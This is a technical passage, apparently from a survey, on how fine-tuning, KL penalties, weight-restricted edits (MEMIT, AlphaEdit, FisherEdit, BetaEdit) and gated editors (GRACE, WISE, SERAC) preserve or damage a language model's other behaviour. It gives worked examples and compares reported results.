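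Researchers also disagree about why the two kinds of training differ. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence with the target as the first argument, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises it with the model as the first argument. In the account he takes from *Retaining by Doing*, supervised training stretches the model's distribution to cover the new answers and draws probability away from old behaviour, while reinforcement learning can shift the new answers and leave the old behaviour where it was. But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that in one such comparison the two objectives also had different targets, one containing only the new behaviour and the other a mixture that included the old, so the preservation of old behaviour can't be attributed to the direction of the divergence alone.

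A developer should therefore treat high KL divergence on the edit task as a warning sign and still run a control set. If several edits work equally well, it is reasonable to choose the one with the lowest KL divergence.

### Two corrections from 2026

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combined a KL penalty with a targeted correction. Language models often answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Across the eight models tested, the model repeated its answer in 37% to 71% of the cases where it had answered the ordinary question correctly, and more often when it was confident.

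Their method, ALiT, builds its training target from the original model's own logits for the ordinary question $x$ and the negated one $x^{\text{neg}}$:

$$z_{\text{target}}=z_0(x)+\beta\,\big[z_0(x^{\text{neg}})-z_0(x)\big]$$

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris", the runner-up, scores 6 on the ordinary question, and they score 8 and 7 on the negated version. Adding "not" moves the scores in the right direction, but "Madrid" still leads. ALiT increases $\beta$ from 1 until another answer leads by 4, as much as "Madrid" led originally. Here that takes $\beta\approx2.67$, which gives scores of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". More confident answers therefore get a stronger correction, up to a limit of $\beta=20$.

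The preservation term compares the edited and original models on the ordinary question, at every token of the original answer. The original model comes first in the comparison, and the term has a weight of 4. These results are for Gemma 3-12B-IT on new questions from PopQA, the dataset it trained on. *Unlikelihood* training lowers the probability of the old answer, and *DPO* trains the model to prefer an alternative to it.

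| Method | Changes its answer when negated | New answer is of the right type | Variety of new answers | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 21.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 22.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 21.6% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 21.2% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 22.0% |

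Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly moved, but this doesn't show that the KL penalty was responsible, because all four trained models used it with the same weight. Accuracy could also stay similar if some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. And although the correction is narrow, it used 14,951 pairs of prompts, so the study doesn't show what would happen with only a handful.

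In the baselines, the protection closely followed the preservation text. The penalty covered ordinary questions, and accuracy on those stayed within a point of the original with every method. It didn't cover the answers to negated questions, where the original model had nearly always named the right type of thing. With DPO, only 43% of the changed answers were still of the right type. Supervised fine-tuning kept the type but repeated the same few answers. ALiT avoided both problems, probably because its target also came from the original model's full distribution, which preserved plausible alternatives.

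In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter its own response. They needed the rest of the model's behaviour to stay fixed, because if training changed how it responded, the labels would no longer match its responses. In a preliminary experiment, they added a KL penalty on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, for 1% of the training samples.

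On held-out conversations, the divergence from the original model was 0.03, which the paper compares to the effect of storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The model also kept its ability to reason at length before answering, which the same training without the penalty had damaged. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions about itself. If 0.03 is an average per token, with the original model as the first argument of the divergence, the model's top choice could still have changed on about one in twelve of the tokens to which the original gave 90% probability. The real number is probably far lower, but only counting the changes could confirm that. The model was trained on about 37,000 examples, so this too is evidence from a large update with a narrow purpose.

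### Which text to preserve

What a KL penalty protects depends on the preservation set, as with a flip penalty. General text is easy to collect and covers many topics thinly. If one passage in 100,000 says who makes a particular kind of car, a random set of 1,000 passages has a 99% chance of containing no such passage. The penalty then won't directly measure the change when "Opel" spreads to the F-150. This may be why MEND's penalty on unrelated inputs didn't preserve the answer about the Golf.

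Text close to the edit protects nearby behaviour better, and it needs no labels either. A developer can write 50 questions about other cars and let the original model supply the probabilities. But they have to leave out inputs the edit is meant to change. If the set contains a rewording of the Astra question, the penalty pulls the edited model back towards "Mahindra", and raising $\lambda$ weakens the correction. Random text will hardly ever contain such a case when the edit corrects a single fact, but it often will when the fault is wider. For example, ordinary conversations include harmless requests that the original model refuses, so a penalty on all of them would preserve the refusals the developer wants to remove. The negation study avoided this conflict by removing "not" from each training prompt, which gives a neighbour whose answer should stay the same.

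The kind of text matters as well as the topic. Web pages suit a model that continues text, like those that Hewitt and colleagues edited. They say little about how a chat model declines a request, asks for clarification or calls a tool, so a developer who wants to keep those habits should include conversations in which they occur. It also matters who wrote the answers in the preservation set. Yoon and colleagues compared their models along the original model's own answers, which directly protects what users used to see. Reinforcement learning usually compares them along answers that the model in training has just written. As Lambert explains, sampling from that model gives a simple estimate of the divergence with the edited model first:

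$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y)-\log p_{\theta_0}(y)\big]$$

Sampling from the edited model can detect a new kind of answer that never appears in the stored ones, but only if the model produces it often enough to appear in the samples.

Some methods, known as *replay*, train on the preservation text itself instead of only comparing the two models on it. Lambert describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with an added next-token loss on documents from its original training data, to recover performance on public benchmarks. This pulls the model towards what people wrote, so unlike a KL penalty it can correct the original model's mistakes, but it can also change outputs that users were happy with. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay with a KL penalty while fine-tuning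 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA. The replay is "approximate" because it uses similar text in place of the original training data, which developers often don't have. With a KL weight of 0.001, the models learned the new task as well as under standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. With a weight of 0.01, they forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less.

Those weights won't necessarily suit other edits. Yoon and colleagues used 4, which is 400 times the larger of the two, with a different loss and different text. It is safer to start with a mixture of general text, realistic conversations and close neighbours, and to record the divergence on each separately. If the outputs drift only on the neighbours, the developer can give those more weight in the penalty without constraining the rest more tightly. The final control set should include inputs of a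 kind that none of the three contains. If the preservation and control texts come from the same collection, as in the canonical-examples study, a good score can't rule out damage to behaviour that the collection doesn't cover.

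## Does restricting which weights change protect other behaviour?

Flip penalties and KL penalties act on the model's outputs during training. A developer can instead restrict the weight change by working out in advance which changes would disturb existing behaviour. The best-known methods of this kind edit facts and treat a weight matrix as a memory.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block with two weight matrices. The first turns the vector for a token into a long list of neuron activations, the *key* $k$. The second, $W$, turns the key into a *value* $v=Wk$, which the layer adds to the token's vector. When a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, for example, the value may carry information that makes "Paris" a more likely answer.

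To see how a matrix can store such pairs, suppose that all keys have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The matrix

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

then returns exactly $v_j$ when multiplied by $k_j$, because every other term is zero. If the keys overlap, the memories mix. With an inner product of 0.6 between $k_1$ and $k_2$, reading $k_1$ gives $v_1+0.6\,v_2$. Training doesn't build $W$ by this formula, so the memory is only a model of what the matrix does, but edits based on it often work.

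ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all take the key at the last token of the subject and use gradient descent to find a new value for it, often one that makes the model overconfident. They differ mainly in how they compute the weight change that maps the key to that value.

### Least squares with a preservation term

Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys to edit and those of $V_1$ their new values. Let $K_0$ hold keys that ordinary text produces and $V_0=WK_0$ their current values. MEMIT chooses the weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

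$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda_1\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|^2$$

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance to everything else. Since $WK_0=V_0$, the second term is just $\lambda_1\|\Delta K_0\|^2$. Writing $R=V_1-WK_1$ for the change that the edited keys still need, and setting the derivative to zero, gives

$$\Delta\big(K_1K_1^\top+\lambda_1K_0K_0^\top\big)=RK_1^\top$$

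$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\big(K_1K_1^\top+\lambda_1K_0K_0^\top\big)^{-1}$$

The developer can do this without a list of stored facts, because $K_0$ appears only in $K_0K_0^\top$, which anyone can compute from unlabelled text. This matrix measures how strongly ordinary text activates each direction.

ROME measures disturbance in the same way but requires the edited key to retrieve its new value exactly. For one key $k$ whose output must change by $r$, the smallest possible disturbance is

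$$\frac{\|r\|^2}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. The denominator is the key's *leverage*, and it is large when the key points in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Editing a distinctive key therefore does less damage than editing one that resembles many others.

In the two-weight model from earlier, inputs play the part of keys and scores the part of values. The edit has to lower the score of $(1,0)$ by 2. If $(0.6,0.8)$ is the only stored key, the formula gives $(-2,1.5)$ for any positive $\lambda_1$, because this change satisfies both terms completely. If $(0,1)$ is stored as well, no change can satisfy everything, and the result depends on $\lambda_1$:

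| $\lambda_1$ | Weight change | Score of (1, 0), should be negative | Score of (0.6, 0.8), should be positive | Score of (0, 1), should be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−1.96, 0.57) | −0.46 | −0.22, wrong | 0.07, wrong |
| 1 | (−1.64, 0.48) | −0.14 | −0.10, wrong | −0.02 |
| 10 | (−0.63, 0.18) | 0.87, edit fails | 0.27 | −0.32 |

With weak preservation, the edit breaks both stored answers, while strong preservation prevents the edit. An intermediate setting comes close to making the edit and keeping both stored answers, but still breaks one of them.

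### Projection onto unused directions

Instead of making this compromise, AlphaEdit allows only weight changes that have no effect on the stored keys $K_0$. It applies $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$, where the matrix $P$ satisfies $PK_0=0$ and so removes the part of the change that would affect those keys. The stored values should then stay the same, however large the change.

If the stored key is $(0.6,0.8)$, the edit can change the weights only along $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is at right angles to it. The edit input has an inner product of 0.8 with that direction, so lowering its score by 2 takes a change of $-2.5$ times $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is $(-2,1.5)$. This leaves the score for $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged. But the change has a length of 2.5, compared with 2 for the unprotected edit, and it raises the score for $(0,1)$, which the unprotected edit did not affect, by 1.5, making a right answer wrong.

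The required change grows as the edit input gets closer to the stored key. If they were only 10 degrees apart, the change would have to be almost six times as large as without protection, and it could affect any input that the stored keys don't represent. If the developer stored both $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$, no direction would be left for the edit, so it would be impossible.

Real layers have thousands of directions, but ordinary text uses nearly all of them at least slightly. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so no direction is completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below a threshold such as 0.02. A change of length $s$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ adds $s^2\mu$ to the disturbance. For a direction counted as unused, this is at most 0.02 when the length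 is 1, but it can reach 2 when the length is 10. The projection therefore protects stored knowledge only as long as the changes stay small.

Liu and colleagues measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's, even though MEMIT has no projection. Their method, BetaEdit, puts MEMIT's preservation term back into the projected problem. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes the projection about every 1,000 edits.

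### How much does the projection do?

The full version of AlphaEdit has two more safeguards. One is a penalty on disturbing the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits, and the other is a *regulariser*, a penalty on the size of the change:

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta P\|^2$$

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of AlphaEdit protects the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen directions exceed AlphaEdit's default threshold, so the projection $P$ is almost the identity matrix and removes very little from a typical change. The projection could still matter, because the stored keys might lie mostly along those few dozen directions. But disabling it, which is a stronger test, hardly changed AlphaEdit's scores over most of the range of $\lambda$. Varying $\lambda$ with the projection in place had a large effect, and editing collapsed at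 $\lambda = 10^{-5}$.

A lower threshold makes the projection remove more directions. This improved the scores on neighbouring facts but sharply reduced the success of the edits, as when both keys were stored in the two-weight model.

One comparison in the same paper suggests that the projection sometimes matters. With $\lambda$ at $10^{-3}$ for both methods, AlphaEdit scored 74.95% on neighbouring facts, and an ablation of FisherEdit that gives every weight the same penalty scored 72.22%. This ablation has the same objective as AlphaEdit without the projection. If the two programs are otherwise alike, the projection raised the score by nearly three points at that setting. It may matter more when the regulariser is weak.

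### Protecting the weights that matter most

A size penalty treats all weights alike, though a model may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), introduced in 2017 for networks that learn one task after another, charges each weight according to its importance:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

In effect, a spring of stiffness $F_i$ ties each weight to its original value $\theta_{0,i}$. $F_i$ is the weight's *Fisher information*, which developers usually estimate by running the original model on sample text and averaging the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight.

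Suppose two weights have importances of 9 and 1, and the score of the input $(1,1)$ has to fall by 2. Lowering both weights by 1 gives a penalty of $9+1=10$ (leaving out the factor $\lambda/2$). Lowering the first by 0.2 and the second by 1.8 also reduces the score by 2, but the penalty is only $0.36+3.24=3.6$.

The penalty approximates the KL penalty on outputs. For a small change $u$ from the original weights,

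$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{edited})\approx\tfrac12\,u^\top Fu$$

Here $F$ is the full Fisher matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights. For a language model, it is far too large to store, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight.

A diagonal penalty can steer an edit away from important weights, but it can't find changes that cancel out, which the two-weight example needs. If importance is measured by squared gradients of the score, protecting $(0.6,0.8)$ gives the weights importances of 0.36 and 0.64. The edit that lowers $(1,0)$ by 2 with the smallest diagonal penalty is then $(-2,0)$, since moving the second weight only adds to the penalty. This is the same as the unprotected edit, and it breaks $(0.6,0.8)$. The full matrix also has an entry of 0.48 for the pair, so a change in the second weight can offset the penalty from the first. The edit with the smallest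 penalty is now $(-2,1.5)$, which leaves the score of $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged.

FisherEdit applies this kind of penalty to MEMIT-style edits. It keeps the terms for the new facts and the earlier edits, and replaces the term for stored keys with the Fisher-weighted size of the change. Yang and colleagues estimated the Fisher values from 1,000 MMLU questions. They then made 975 CounterFact edits to each of three models, in batches of 100. To check whether FisherEdit's advantage came only from weaker regularisation, they also ran AlphaEdit with four values of $\lambda$ on each model. The table shows AlphaEdit's results at the default $\lambda$ and at the best of the four values.

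| Model | Method | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit, default | 90.2% | 73.3% |
| | AlphaEdit, best setting | 90.8% | 75.0% |
| | FisherEdit | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit, default | 64.2% | 66.4% |
| | AlphaEdit, best setting | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| | FisherEdit | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit, default | 75.8% | 72.8% |
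| | AlphaEdit, best setting | 76.6% | 73.1% |
| | FisherEdit | 79.5% | 73.3% |

All the methods made the new answer more probable than the old on at least 99% of the edit prompts. FisherEdit's advantage over a tuned AlphaEdit on neighbouring facts is less than one percentage point on every model, so its clearer gain is on rewordings. The pattern was the same in three repeats on Llama with the edits in different orders, where FisherEdit averaged 73.9% on neighbouring facts and 92.7% on rewordings, compared with 73.8% and 90.2% for default AlphaEdit.

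The Fisher values seem to contain useful information. Replacing them with random numbers lowered all three scores. In Llama, replacing only the highest 1% with a typical value lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 1.65 points, about half the advantage that the Fisher values gave over an equal penalty on all weights. Estimating them also takes little data. With 50 questions instead of 1,000, the score on neighbouring facts fell only from 75.1% to 74.2%, which is encouraging for developers who have few examples of any kind.

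FisherEdit also did better than AlphaEdit on broader tests. On Llama, default AlphaEdit noticeably lowered scores on programming problems (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), while scores with FisherEdit stayed stable. With FisherEdit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000.

But both methods did badly on the RippleEdits benchmark, where the questions whose answers should stay unchanged include ones about other facts on the edited subject. After 1,000 edits to Olmo, the correct answer to these questions was more probable than the edit target only 42.3% of the time with FisherEdit and 33.4% with AlphaEdit. RLEdit scored 82.6%, but only 7% of its edits succeeded, so its score is probably close to the unedited model's. The low scores for FisherEdit and AlphaEdit fit the earlier finding that edits spread to other questions about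 the same subject. Restricting the weight change doesn't stop this spread, because those questions produce nearly the same key as the edit.

### With one edit or a few hundred

Most of these methods are designed for long series of edits. On short series, their advantage in preserving other facts mostly disappears. BetaEdit includes a comparison after 300 sequential edits. Its scoring is stricter than usual because the right answer has to be the model's top choice, not just more probable than the edit target.

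| | Llama-3-8B, rewordings | Llama-3-8B, neighbouring facts | Qwen3-4B, neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.2% | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| MEMIT, with a penalty on disturbing earlier edits | 61.0% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 71.5% | 19.4% | 12.8% |
| BetaEdit | 70.4% | 19.0% | 13.0% |

On Llama, MEMIT preserved neighbouring facts best, but its edits carried over to fewer rewordings. On Qwen, the three methods were within half a point of each other. For a few edits, MEMIT's simple preservation term seems to protect other facts about as well as the newer safeguards do, and the strength of that term is worth choosing carefully.

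These averages also hide some losses. A fall from 22.3% to 21.5% means that the edits reduced the number of correct neighbouring answers by about 4%, net of any wrong answers they happened to correct.

### How damage builds up

Two papers from 2024 showed that repeated edits can ruin a model. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Gu, Xu and colleagues, reported that edited models lost general abilities and proposed a remedy called RECT, which sets the smaller entries of each weight change to zero. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, described a slow decline followed by a sudden collapse.

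Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the sudden part. In the simplest kind of edit (with $C$ equal to the identity), the new value replaces the old one along the direction of the key and nothing else in the matrix changes. The squared size of the matrix therefore changes by

$$\|W_n\|^2-\|W_{n-1}\|^2=\frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

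The new values tend to be longer than the old ones, so the matrix grows. A larger matrix makes the search for the next value settle on a longer one, so the growth is roughly exponential. If each edit added 0.1% to the squared size, for instance, the matrix would be about 1.6 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 12 times after 5,000.

Their fix, *norm-anchor scaling*, measures the typical length of new values on the original model and rescales every later value to that length. On Llama-3-8B, it delayed MEMIT's collapse from about 400 edits to 1,500, and AlphaEdit's from about 4,000 to beyond the end of the test. These are results for the full CounterFact dataset, 20,877 edits made one at a time:

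| Model | Method | Edit success | Rewordings | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| | AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| | Norm-anchor scaling | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unedited | 12.6% | 15.3% | 86.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 84.6% | 58.4% | 69.0% |
| | Norm-anchor scaling | 90.4% | 55.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 15.1% | 17.6% | 83.7% |
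| | AlphaEdit | 62.7% | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| | Norm-anchor scaling | 98.7% | 90.7% | 60.8% |

The norm-anchor rows presumably use AlphaEdit as the underlying editor, since on Llama only that combination lasted through the whole series of edits. Scores on most general language tasks also stayed stable, but the edited Llama still lost 29 points on neighbouring facts, so preventing collapse did not prevent collateral damage. The rescaling also gives little protection when there is only one edit. On 1,000 separate single edits, it changed the score on neighbouring facts by less than 0.2 points.

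A penalty on disturbing earlier edits also delays collapse. After 2,000 edits in the BetaEdit experiments, Llama-3-8B had 95.6% edit success with this penalty and 0% without it. Liu and colleagues prove that the penalty keeps the total weight change smaller if the edits don't work against each other. Without the penalty, each edit adds to directions that earlier edits have already changed.

In those experiments, 73.2% of BetaEdit's edits still worked after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, while every other method scored zero. BetaEdit also preserved general knowledge (an MMLU score of 57.4%). But the share of neighbouring facts for which the model's top answer was correct fell from 21.8% to 10.2%.

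BetaEdit also depends on each fact having its own subject. When the researchers edited at the last token of the prompt instead of at the subject, success on Llama was only 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap heavily. A correction to a wider behaviour often has no subject and could have the same problem.

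#### Long passages instead of single facts

*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) teaches the model a passage of text with each edit. It reverses the roles of AlphaEdit's two safeguards. A strict projection protects the keys of earlier edits, which are few enough to leave room for new edits, and a soft preservation term like MEMIT's protects everything else. The method also chooses which tokens to edit by their leverage, because the same change disturbs other behaviour less at a distinctive key.

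After 500 passages, one at a time (or 354 on the smallest benchmark), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reproduced the taught texts with a BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning) of 71 to 77 on three benchmarks. On two of these, MEMIT scored below 10, and on the third it scored 10.5. The model's general abilities barely moved:

| Test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before editing | After 500 passages with ManiEdit |
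|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 76.5% | 76.5% |

With RECT and with AnyEdit, a method made for long passages, accuracy on all three tests was close to zero after 100 edits. With MOSE, the strongest rival at learning the passages, it fell that low by 500 edits. Editing in passages seems to damage a model much more than editing in single facts, for which the same kinds of method often last thousands of edits. The three tests are a weak check on neighbouring facts, though, because judging grammar or sentiment needs almost no factual knowledge.

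### Why results for the same method disagree

Each of these papers reports that its own method keeps working through more edits than competing methods, but the competing methods do much better in some papers than in others. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tests AlphaEdit without proposing a rival method. Suresh and Hariharan ran the official code on the models from the original paper, and after 2,000 edits AlphaEdit's main scores closely matched the published ones. They then continued to 10,000 edits, where the original paper had stopped at 3,000. The table compares their edit success on CounterFact with figures from the other papers.

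| Source | Edits | MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FisherEdit, by Yang and colleagues | 975 | 48.0% | 99.8% | |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 2,000 | | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 5,000 | | 49.0% | 48.3% |
| BetaEdit, by Liu and colleagues | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 95.9% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | 10,000 | | 69.4% | 97.8% |
| BetaEdit, by Liu and colleagues | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 82.6% |
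| Norm anchors, by Liu and colleagues | 20,877 | 51.0% | 66.3% | 62.7% |

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. The BetaEdit paper counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice, so a ruined model scores 0%. The other papers require only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, and a ruined model gets about half of these comparisons right. In the norm-anchor experiments, MEMIT ended with 50.95% edit success and 49.05% on neighbouring facts. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model gave the same answer the higher probability whatever the question.

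Authors also set up rival methods differently. In the FisherEdit tests, MEMIT was already no better than chance after 975 edits. In the BetaEdit tests, where MEMIT was given a penalty for disturbing earlier edits, it reached 87.1% after 5,000. Tuning also affects the comparison. FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit on Llama, averaged over three scores, shrank from 1.10 points to 0.29 once Yang and colleagues had tuned AlphaEdit's regulariser.

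The results for GPT-J after 5,000 edits are harder to reconcile. AlphaEdit scored 48.3% in the reproduction and 95.9% in the BetaEdit paper, under the stricter scoring. A fault in the reproduction's evaluation seems likely. All four models tested at 5,000 edits scored between 48% and 49.3%, and the GPT-J score recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, though another 5,000 edits could hardly restore thousands of lost facts. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. The two studies may also have differed in batch size (the reproduction's standard was 100 edits, and the BetaEdit paper used one), but that would not explain the recovery.

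The evidence of a breakdown is more consistent for Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit collapsed at about 4,000 edits in the norm-anchor experiments and had failed completely by 5,000 in the BetaEdit paper. In the reproduction, Llama's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from over 0.8 to under 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that only sound unsafe. No edit concerned refusals, so this is collateral damage that a test of neighbouring facts would miss.

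The damage also depends on the model. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, the score on neighbouring facts had fallen from 84.0% to 80.0% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 85.1% to 60.0% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-2-2B, most edits failed, but the score still fell by 31 points. Gemma rescales the output of each feed-forward block, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this breaks AlphaEdit's assumption that a change in the value passes on unaltered. Phi-3, which combines some of its weight matrices, hardly took up the edits.

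They also found that text generated after editing was often incoherent, even when the usual scores matched the original paper's. They fixed one fault in the text-generation code, but the problem persisted, so they couldn't tell whether the editing or the software caused it. The usual scores would not show this damage because they compare the probabilities of given answers.

### Does changing fewer weights keep an edit local?

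Some repairs change only a few neurons, or a *circuit*, a small group of components that together produce a behaviour. The key-value picture helps to explain what this achieves. Each entry of the key is one neuron's activation, and each column of $W$ is the vector that this neuron adds to the output. If a developer changes neuron $i$'s column by $\delta$, the block's output for an input with key $k$ changes by

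$$k_i\,\delta$$

Changing a neuron's outgoing weights has no effect on inputs for which the neuron is silent and a large effect on inputs that activate it strongly. Collateral damage therefore depends on how many inputs activate the changed neurons, not on how many neurons changed. In many language models, neurons are rarely exactly silent, so even a small change affects nearly every input to some degree.

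Changing fewer weights can do more harm, as in the two-weight example. The edit $(-2,0)$ changes one weight and breaks the answer for $(0.6,0.8)$. The edit $(-2,1.5)$ changes both weights and preserves the answer, because the second change compensates for the first. A rule that allowed only one weight to change would exclude the edit that is safer for this input.

After output-vector editing changed up to 20 neurons per memorised passage, OLMo-7B handled ordinary text almost as well as before but lost more than half of its correct predictions of the suppressed tokens in other sentences. Changing fewer neurons did less damage, but even those edits were local only in the sense that most text didn't depend on what they changed.

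A developer can look for neurons that are active on the edit examples but nearly inactive on a preservation set. The preservation set matters because, with only five edit examples, choosing neurons by their activation on those examples alone would also pick out neurons that respond to almost any question. Sense fine-tuning chooses its vectors by a similar comparison, but it did more damage than other methods on hard negatives (inputs that closely resemble the edit but should not change) unless the cap on overall loss was strict. Editing even well-chosen components can therefore affect these inputs.

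An edit is perfectly local only if the model never uses the changed weights on out-of-scope inputs. The repaired robot model came close, because it uses an edited row of its embedding table only when the corresponding token appears in the instruction.

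## Can an edit be applied only to the inputs it is meant for?

A developer can deliberately build in the kind of separation that kept the robot repair local. They freeze the whole original model, add a correction beside it, and use a *gate* to turn the correction on or off for each input. When the correction is off, the output is exactly what the original model would have produced, including any mistakes.

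In the two-weight model, no weight change could correct $(1,0)$ and keep the answers for both $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$. A gate makes that edit possible. Suppose the developer leaves the weights alone and adds one neuron with activation $\max(0,\,x_1-0.6)$, where $x_1$ is the first number of the input. The model then adds −5 times this activation to the score.

| Input | Original score | Activation | New score |
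|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edit input | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8), correct when positive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), correct when negative | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.6), correct when positive | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1, now wrong |

The edit works and both old answers stay the same, but the neuron also fires on $(0.8,0.6)$ and makes a correct answer wrong. Raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8 would prevent this, but the edit would then miss any rewording that is as far from the edit input as $(0.8,0.6)$ is.

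### Four ways to build the gate

Transformer-Patcher, from 2023, resembles this example. It adds a neuron to the model for each mistake. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025) note in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that such neurons both set an edit's scope and steer the output. The incoming weights determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the outgoing weights hold the correction. The neuron can switch off completely only if its activation function can output exactly zero.

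*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) describes two designs that also work inside a single layer. GRACE keeps a lookup table in which each entry has a key (the layer's internal vector for an edit prompt), a replacement vector and an *acceptance radius*. If a new input's vector falls within a key's radius, GRACE overwrites that vector with the entry's replacement. WISE copies one weight matrix and writes all edits into the copy, its *side memory*. It sends a token through the copy only when the outputs of the copy and the original matrix for that token differ enough.

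Mitchell and colleagues introduced SERAC in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. It leaves the original model unchanged and stores the edits as text. A *scope classifier* estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 50%, a separate *counterfactual model* generates the answer from the corresponding edit and the input. Otherwise, the original model answers.

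SERAC's counterfactual model takes the edit as input, which gives it an advantage over methods that replay a stored answer. Those methods would wrongly answer "Boris Johnson" to the earlier question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", but the counterfactual model can infer "the UK". It can also follow an instruction that has no labelled answer, such as "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative".

### The damage moves into the gate's errors

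Freezing the original model doesn't abolish negative flips, but it confines them to inputs on which the gate fires. Let $a$ be the share of out-of-scope inputs that the original model gets right, $f$ the share of those on which the gate wrongly fires, and $w$ the share of those firings that produce a wrong answer. Then

$$\text{NFR}=a\,f\,w$$

If, on out-of-scope inputs, the original model is right 80% of the time, the gate fires 2% of the time, and the answer is wrong 90% of the time when the gate fires, then the NFR is $0.80\times0.02\times0.90=0.0144$, or 1.44%. This assumes the gate fires independently of whether the original answer was right. A gate that misfired mostly on questions the model already got wrong would do less harm.

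Mitchell and colleagues measured the two parts of SERAC separately on question answering:

| Input | Gate decides correctly | Counterfactual model would be right |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, reworded | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| In scope, needs reasoning from the edit | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Out of scope, random | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Out of scope, hard negative | 96.7% | 4.2% |

A misfire therefore produces a wrong answer about 90% of the time or more. If the original model is right 80% of the time, these rates imply an NFR of about 0.3% on random questions and 2.5% on hard negatives.

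The gate did much worse on a fact-checking task, where it misfired on 0.7% of random claims but 29.4% of hard ones. Many of the hard claims depend on a number, such as whether coronavirus had caused 105,000 deaths or 111,000. A fast classifier that summarises the edit and the input as separate vectors easily loses that difference. A slower classifier that processes the two texts together reduced the share of out-of-scope outputs that changed from 24.7% to 7.4%.

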